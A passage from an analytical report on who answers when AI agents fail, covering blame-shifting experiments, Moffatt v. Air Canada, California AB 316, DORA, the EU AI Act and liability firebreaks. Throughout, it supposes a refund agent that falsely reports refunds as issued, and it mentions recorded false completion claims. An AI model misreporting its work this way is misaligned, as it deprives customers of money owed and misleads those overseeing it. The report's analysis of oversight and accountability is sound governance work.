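Across all four lawsuits, the company did not take on the AI's full share in 71 of 97 such verdicts. The user's share rose in 48 of them and the victim's in 40. Much of this was rescaling, since removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. But in 26 of 95 verdicts, the victim or the user gained more than rescaling would explain. One juror first assigned 10% to the victim, 15% to the AI and 40% to the company, then raised the victim's share to 25% and lowered the company's to 30%.

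Blaming the AI would have been an unreliable defence for the restaurant owner, because jurors would have assigned some of that blame to him. It could have been worse for the neighbour, since victims who share the fault usually receive less compensation. These jurors decided alone and online, without lawyers, so real juries may divide fault differently.

### From small games to organisations

Participants could expect to gain at most about 25 cents by lying to Köbis and colleagues. An airline has far more to gain from a false report, and more to lose if a court or regulator finds out. The games also leave out most of what organisations use to keep people honest. Bartling and Fischbacher's players were anonymous, and even in the repeated version they couldn't build a reputation because their groups changed. A contract can make an airline owe the $686 regardless of who was at fault, but the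 receivers in Zurich had no way to arrange this.

Contracts and audits only help if somebody uses them, though. The Zurich receivers knew who had made each choice, but a customer whose refund never arrives doesn't know whether the agent, the airline or the bank is responsible, or what the airline told its agent to do. Escaping blame should be easier in that situation than in the game.

Some evidence also suggests that the games reflect real-world behavior. Köbis and colleagues cite research showing that people who cheat in die-roll tasks are more likely to dodge fares. They also mention that the US Justice Department sued for price fixing over rental-pricing software that its seller marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". Bartling and Fischbacher quote a consultancy whose interim executives make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent managers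 start "untainted by any residual negative feelings". Companies pay for that service, so shifting blame must be worth something outside the laboratory.

The direction of these effects is therefore more believable than their size, though even the direction can depend on the task. Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) found that delegating made people more cooperative in a game about avoiding a shared loss (*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*). Delegation seems most likely to make people act unethically when they profit from the delegate's misconduct and that misconduct harms someone else.

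### Vague instructions and no check

Suppose the airline tells its agent to resolve as many cases as possible and looks only at the weekly total. If the agent closes cases without paying, the airline keeps the money even though nobody there asked it to lie. The managers may believe they run an honest operation. If people find out, they may blame the agent first and then the clerk who was supposed to watch it.

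Delegators often lack the knowledge to specify a task fully, so a vague instruction doesn't prove bad faith. What the airline does afterwards is better evidence. If it really had to leave the method open, it still wants to know whether customers got their refunds, which is easy to check. The vagueness is harder to excuse if the airline profits from false reports and avoids such an easy check.

The airline can remove much of the temptation by defining the goal so that a case counts as resolved only when the ledger shows the refund. Anyone who wanted to cheat would then have to change that definition in writing, like the participants in Köbis and colleagues' study who had to spell out each false report. About a quarter of those participants cheated anyway, so the airline would still have to check the ledger.

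## Law and moral argument on who answers

Participants in some experiments let delegators shift much of the blame to a delegate, but courts and legislatures have been less willing to allow this. The texts below mostly keep responsibility with whoever chose to delegate, though they vary widely in how much checking they require.

### A chatbot's wrong advice

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy, explained on another page of the website, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused.

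In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

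Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

Reasonable care doesn't require a guarantee of accuracy, so an airline that tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence. The ruling doesn't indicate how much testing would be enough, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Rivers also wrote that the airline is responsible for all the information on its website, which seems to leave little room for such a defence. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, because it came from a small-claims tribunal.

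Air Canada's lack of evidence also hurt its case. It relied on contract terms that it never produced. It also didn't show what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of about C$380 per flight. A tribunal may likewise accept a customer's account if the airline keeps no record of what its agent did.

Moffatt concerned bad advice rather than a false claim that a task was done. If an airline's agent falsely reports issuing a $686 refund, the customer would not normally have to prove carelessness to get the refund, because the airline owes the money whatever its agent wrote. The false report matters more for additional losses. Suppose the customer believes it, pays a bill and incurs a $35 overdraft charge. To recover the $35 on the ground used in Moffatt, the customer would have to show that the airline was careless in reporting the refund. The airline would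 have trouble denying carelessness if one database query would have shown that the refund had not been issued.

### California bars one defence

A California statute rules out a similar argument. The text in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that it autonomously caused the harm the plaintiff blames on it. The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

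Lawmakers worried about a gap in tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, responsibility in tort depends on human action, and a defendant can escape it when the harm has an independent cause. A system that makes its own decisions could look like such a cause.

Under AB 316, the plaintiff still has to prove the claim, and defendants may still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of other people or companies. The statute imposes no duty to check anything.

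Defendants can no longer use "the AI did it on its own" as a defence, but arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do may still help them. Courts will find it difficult to distinguish the two arguments because, in practice, both will often describe the same event.

### Financial firms and their suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is much more about checking. It applies to banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial entities, so it wouldn't cover the airline but could well cover its payment processor. Under Article 28 (official text on EUR-Lex), a financial firm that buys computing services from outside providers remains "fully responsible" at all times for its obligations under the Act and financial services law.

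The firm must investigate a supplier before signing a contract. It must decide in advance, based on the risk, how often to audit the supplier and what to examine. Its auditors must have the skills to audit complex services. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract has to set numerical performance targets and give the firm continuing rights to monitor, inspect and audit. The firm also needs a tested plan for leaving the supplier.

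Fixing the audit schedule in advance helps keep a firm auditing even when it finds nothing wrong. But DORA requires firms to check suppliers, not individual results, so a bank could follow every rule while an agent made false claims between audits. The phrase "fully responsible" refers to duties that regulators enforce. Other law determines whether a customer gets compensation.

Suppliers often use subcontractors. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) sets conditions for subcontracting services that support a financial firm's critical or important functions. The supplier must be able to identify the subcontractors involved, and those subcontractors must give the firm the same rights of access and inspection as the supplier does. Both the firm and the supplier need enough staff and expertise to monitor the risks. The firm can object before the supplier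 makes a significant change to the subcontracting chain.

A firm may use its supplier's assessment of a subcontractor, but this does not limit the firm's final responsibility. By the same reasoning, signed attestations can help a delegator check, but they don't transfer the delegator's duty to anyone else.

### The AI Act's duties and their dates

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "deployers", organisations that use an AI system in their work. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the regulator. They must also keep automatically generated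 logs for at least six months, but only those under their control. An airline whose vendor holds the logs might have nothing to keep unless its contract gives it access.

None of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed them in 2026. For high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, they now start on December 2, 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. For high-risk AI built into other products, they start on August 2, 2028, according to the law firm VdA. An ordinary refund agent doesn't appear to fall into either group, so Article 26 may never apply to it. If the same airline used an agent to screen job applicants, that agent would be covered from December 2027.

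### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit what an agent can do and which tools it can reach, to require human approval at important points such as before irreversible actions, and to test agents before release and monitor them afterwards. It also recommends training human reviewers and auditing whether their oversight still works.

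Bucci and Lu propose that a system should refuse to act when it can't confirm its authority, even during an outage. They also want it to check its authority each time it acts, since a permission that was valid in the morning may have ended by the afternoon. These checks only cover whether an agent may act, so a refund that passes them all may still never arrive.

| Text | Who has to follow it | Status in December 2026 | Checking required |
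|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Air Canada; other courts may find it persuasive | Decided in February 2024 | Reasonable care that statements to customers are accurate |
| AB 316 | Defendants in California who developed, modified or used AI | In force | None |
| DORA and its subcontracting rules | EU financial firms | In force | Investigation of suppliers, planned audits, and monitoring of critical services down the chain |
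| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Competent human oversight, monitoring and kept logs |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Published in January 2026 | Approval of important actions, testing, monitoring, and audits of human oversight |

None of these texts specifically requires the airline to look up a refund before it closes the case. Its legal reason to do so is mostly indirect, in that it will have to pay if the refund turns out to be missing.

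### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine normally meets this condition, but a machine that learns can act on rules that nobody wrote and that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for what the machines do.

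The argument is most convincing when everyone has been careful. Suppose the developer trained its model to report honestly, the vendor tested the agent on thousands of cases, and the airline watched its early work closely. The agent then fails in a way none of them had seen before, while another airline that took the same care happens to have no failure. Blaming only the first airline would punish it for bad luck. People readily accept that nobody is to blame for a lightning strike, so insisting that somebody must be to blame doesn't answer the argument.

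However, responsibility doesn't require anyone to foresee the particular event. A delivery company can't predict which of its vans will crash, but it knows that some will. Researchers have recorded thousands of false completion claims, so an airline that deploys a refund agent in 2026 can expect some of its reports to be false. The gap is narrow for this kind of failure and wider for something like the invented murder tip, which few people would have predicted.

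In 2021 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the problem into gaps in blame, in people's ability to explain what happened, in answering to the public, and in taking care beforehand. A company can be blameless for an error and still owe an explanation, which it can give only if it kept records.

### Those who choose and benefit

One can also reply to Matthias that the delegator should bear the loss even if nobody is at fault. The airline chose to use an agent and saves on wages by doing so, while the customer whose refund disappeared had no part in that choice. If customers had to absorb the agent's failures, the airline would profit from a risk it imposes on them. Many legal systems already make employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employers hired and supervised them carefully.

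The airline can also spread the loss. If 0.5% of its $686 refunds go wrong despite its checks, the loss averages $3.43 per refund, which it can build into its prices. A customer would lose the whole $686. Having to pay for failures also gives the airline a financial reason to look for them.

The principle is harder to apply when several parties benefit. The vendor earns a fee, the developer sells access to its model, and passengers may get cheaper tickets. The delegator is also not always the richer party. The restaurant owner in the mock lawsuit on AI blame wanted a faster website, and his agent cost a neighbour $100,000. He chose to use the agent and stood to benefit, which is a reason for him to pay before the neighbour does. But he may not have the money, so the principle needs insurance to work.

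A company that uses software isn't quite like an employer, because an employer is usually liable for a wrong that an employee committed, and software can't commit a wrong in the legal sense. The Civil Resolution Tribunal avoided this problem by treating an airline chatbot's statement as the airline's own.

### The moral crumple zone

Matthias worried that nobody could fairly be blamed, while the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that organisations would blame somebody anyway. In a 2019 paper, Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

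One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. An indicator in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, so it was in effect a false completion claim. Many accounts emphasised the operators' errors, although the design of the control room had helped to mislead them.

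An airline can create a crumple zone without meaning to. Suppose a clerk has to approve 400 closed cases in an eight-hour day, and checking one properly takes ten minutes. The clerk can check only 48 and must approve the other 352 unseen or fall behind. If one of those 352 turns out to be false, the clerk will be on record as having approved it. Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding people to a delegation chain merely to absorb liability.

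They also describe how the same result can come about more slowly. As agents take over routine work, people get less practice and handle only the difficult cases, while remaining accountable for them. They suggest deliberately giving people some routine tasks to maintain their skills. Article 26 of the AI Act would partly help, because it requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't explicitly require them to have enough time.

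Elish's argument does not excuse every human reviewer. A clerk deserves some blame if the screen shows the ledger entry beside the approval button and the clerk has time to read it but never does. Blame should depend on whether the reviewer could have caught the error with the time, information and authority available.

### Does a duty to answer require the power to check?

Delegators sometimes defend themselves with an argument like this:

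1. It is unfair to make people answer for a result they could not influence.
2. A delegator influences a delegate's result by checking it.
3. So a delegator that cannot check the result should not have to answer for it.

The second step is wrong, or at least incomplete. A delegator also influences the result by choosing the delegate, limiting its authority and deciding whether to delegate at all. An airline may be unable to inspect its vendor's records because it signed a contract that didn't give it the right to. A drunk driver who can no longer steer is still responsible for the crash, having earlier decided to drink and drive. Likewise, an airline that accepted such a contract can't use its inability to inspect the records as an excuse.

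DORA in effect reverses the argument. Because the financial firm will have to answer for what the supplier does, it must secure the power to check the supplier's work before signing the contract. If it can't, it should not delegate a critical function to that supplier.

The argument does protect people who never had such a choice. The airline's clerk did not design the approval screen, and the subpostmasters could not see how Horizon reached its figures or choose a different system. Small businesses that can't negotiate audit rights with a large AI company fall between these cases and the airline's. They can refuse the service in theory, but if all their competitors use it, refusing may put them out of business, so they deserve less blame than an airline that never asked for access.

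So blame seems to require the power to check, or at least an earlier chance to insist on it, but compensation doesn't. Even when an error that loses money is nobody's fault, somebody has to bear the loss, and that is the customer unless someone compensates them. The only choice is who should bear it, and the customer usually had the least say in the arrangement and the least ability to check.

### Three delegates and one lost refund

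A longer chain shows how far blame and compensation can diverge. Suppose the airline hires company B to run its orchestrator. B passes refunds to company C's payments agent, which uses a transfer service from company D. C's agent copies a card number from the wrong booking, and D sends $686 to a stranger's card, exactly as instructed. B signs a false attestation that it checked C's work. The airline's clerk approves the case on a screen that doesn't show the card. The stranger's bank can't recover the money.

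The airline pays the customer a second $686. B's contract with the airline requires B to cover such losses in full, but B's contract with C limits what C owes to $100.

| Party | Fair share of the blame | Final share of the $686 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | Some, for accepting a check that ignored the card | $0 |
| Clerk | None, because the screen did not show the card | $0 |
| B | Much of it, for vouching for a check it never made | $586 |
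| C | Depends on how well it had tested for such mix-ups | $100 |
| D | None, because it followed a valid instruction | $0 |

Now suppose that B had checked carefully, the airline's screen had shown the card, and nobody could have foreseen or detected C's error. Nobody would be to blame, as in Matthias's gap, but under the same contracts B would still lose $586 and C $100. If B went bankrupt, the airline might have to bear the whole $686, though it would be no more to blame than before. Contracts determine who pays, and their terms may reflect bargaining power more than fault.

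Making B pay is less unfair than it may seem, because B chose C, agreed to the $100 limit, and is better placed than the airline to check C's work. It also gives B a reason to check next time. The customer deals only with the airline and doesn't need to know that the other companies exist, which is much better for the customer than having to sue whichever company made the mistake.

If the case reached a court in California, none of the four companies could defend itself by arguing that an AI had acted autonomously, but each could still argue that the others were at fault. Resolving this would require a record of who delegated what to whom. Bucci and Lu want designers to make such a record possible from the start, because each organisation in a chain may keep only its own records.

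### Liability firebreaks

The longer the chain, the less realistic it is to expect the person at the top to check the far end. Tomašev and colleagues warn of an "accountability vacuum" in such chains. One cause is that each agent carries out any instruction its safety rules don't forbid, without considering whether it still matches what the principal wanted. Their proposed remedy is a liability firebreak, named after the cleared strips of land that stop a forest fire from spreading. At certain points in the chain, fixed by contract, an agent has two options:

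- It takes on full liability for everything that happens further down, in effect insuring the user against failures by later agents.
- It stops and asks the human principal for a new grant of authority.

Suppose the airline's contract places a firebreak where B hands refunds to C. If B takes on the liability, the airline can claim any loss from B, whatever C or D did. B would charge for this, and would need at least $3.43 per refund to cover its losses if its own checks leave 0.5% of refunds wrong and the money can't be recovered. If B stops instead, the airline can investigate C, set a limit on the amount, require an extra check or refuse. The airline would not otherwise have made a deliberate decision about C.

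Tomašev and colleagues call the liability "non-transitive", so B could not redirect the airline's claim to C. They don't say whether B could then recover its money from C. Insurers can often recover from whoever caused a loss, and letting B do the same would preserve C's reason to be careful.

A firebreak at every handover would produce too many requests for anyone to read. Tomašev and colleagues would apply stricter firebreaks to irreversible tasks. For the airline, that could mean no firebreak for looking up a booking and one before any agent sends money.

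The option to stop and ask also has a weakness, because B would have an incentive to ask every time. Taking on liability costs B money, while sending a request costs almost nothing. A manager who approved hundreds of requests a day would in effect take back the liability without learning anything about the risk, and would then be in a moral crumple zone. A contract could reduce this danger by limiting which decisions B may hand back and by requiring each request to name the next delegate, the amount at risk and how B will check the result. If a request lacks that information, B should remain liable even if the manager approves it.

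### Software cannot pay

An agent that "takes on liability" has no money of its own, so its promise is worth something only if a person or company backs it and a court can make them pay. If the agent belongs to a company with no assets, the promise gives no protection.

The advance deposit that Tomašev and colleagues propose covers losses only up to its amount. If B deposits $500 and three refunds of $686 each go to strangers, the airline loses $2,058. It can recover $500 from the deposit and would have to claim the remaining $1,558 from B in the ordinary way. A deposit large enough to cover every possible loss would make the service expensive and exclude small providers.

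Insurance covers rare losses more cheaply, as long as the losses don't happen together. Many agents run on the same few models, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that the agents could therefore fail at the same time. If an update led B's agents to send 1,000 refunds to the wrong cards in one day, the loss would be $686,000. An insurer that covered many companies using the same model could face similar claims from all of them at once.

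In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study a more radical answer, making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing damage they cause. A group of experts objected publicly the following year, and the EU did not adopt the idea. The proposal had a precedent in companies, which are also legal persons without minds. But someone would still have to supply the robot's money, and could use its separate status to limit what victims recover. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would have had a similar effect, leaving Moffatt with a claim against something that owned nothing.

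The price of these guarantees also affects who gets reliable service. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury, with poorer users relying on agents that nobody checks or insures. They propose a minimum level of reliability for everyone. An airline could meet part of that standard for refunds by running the database query for every customer, whatever the fare.
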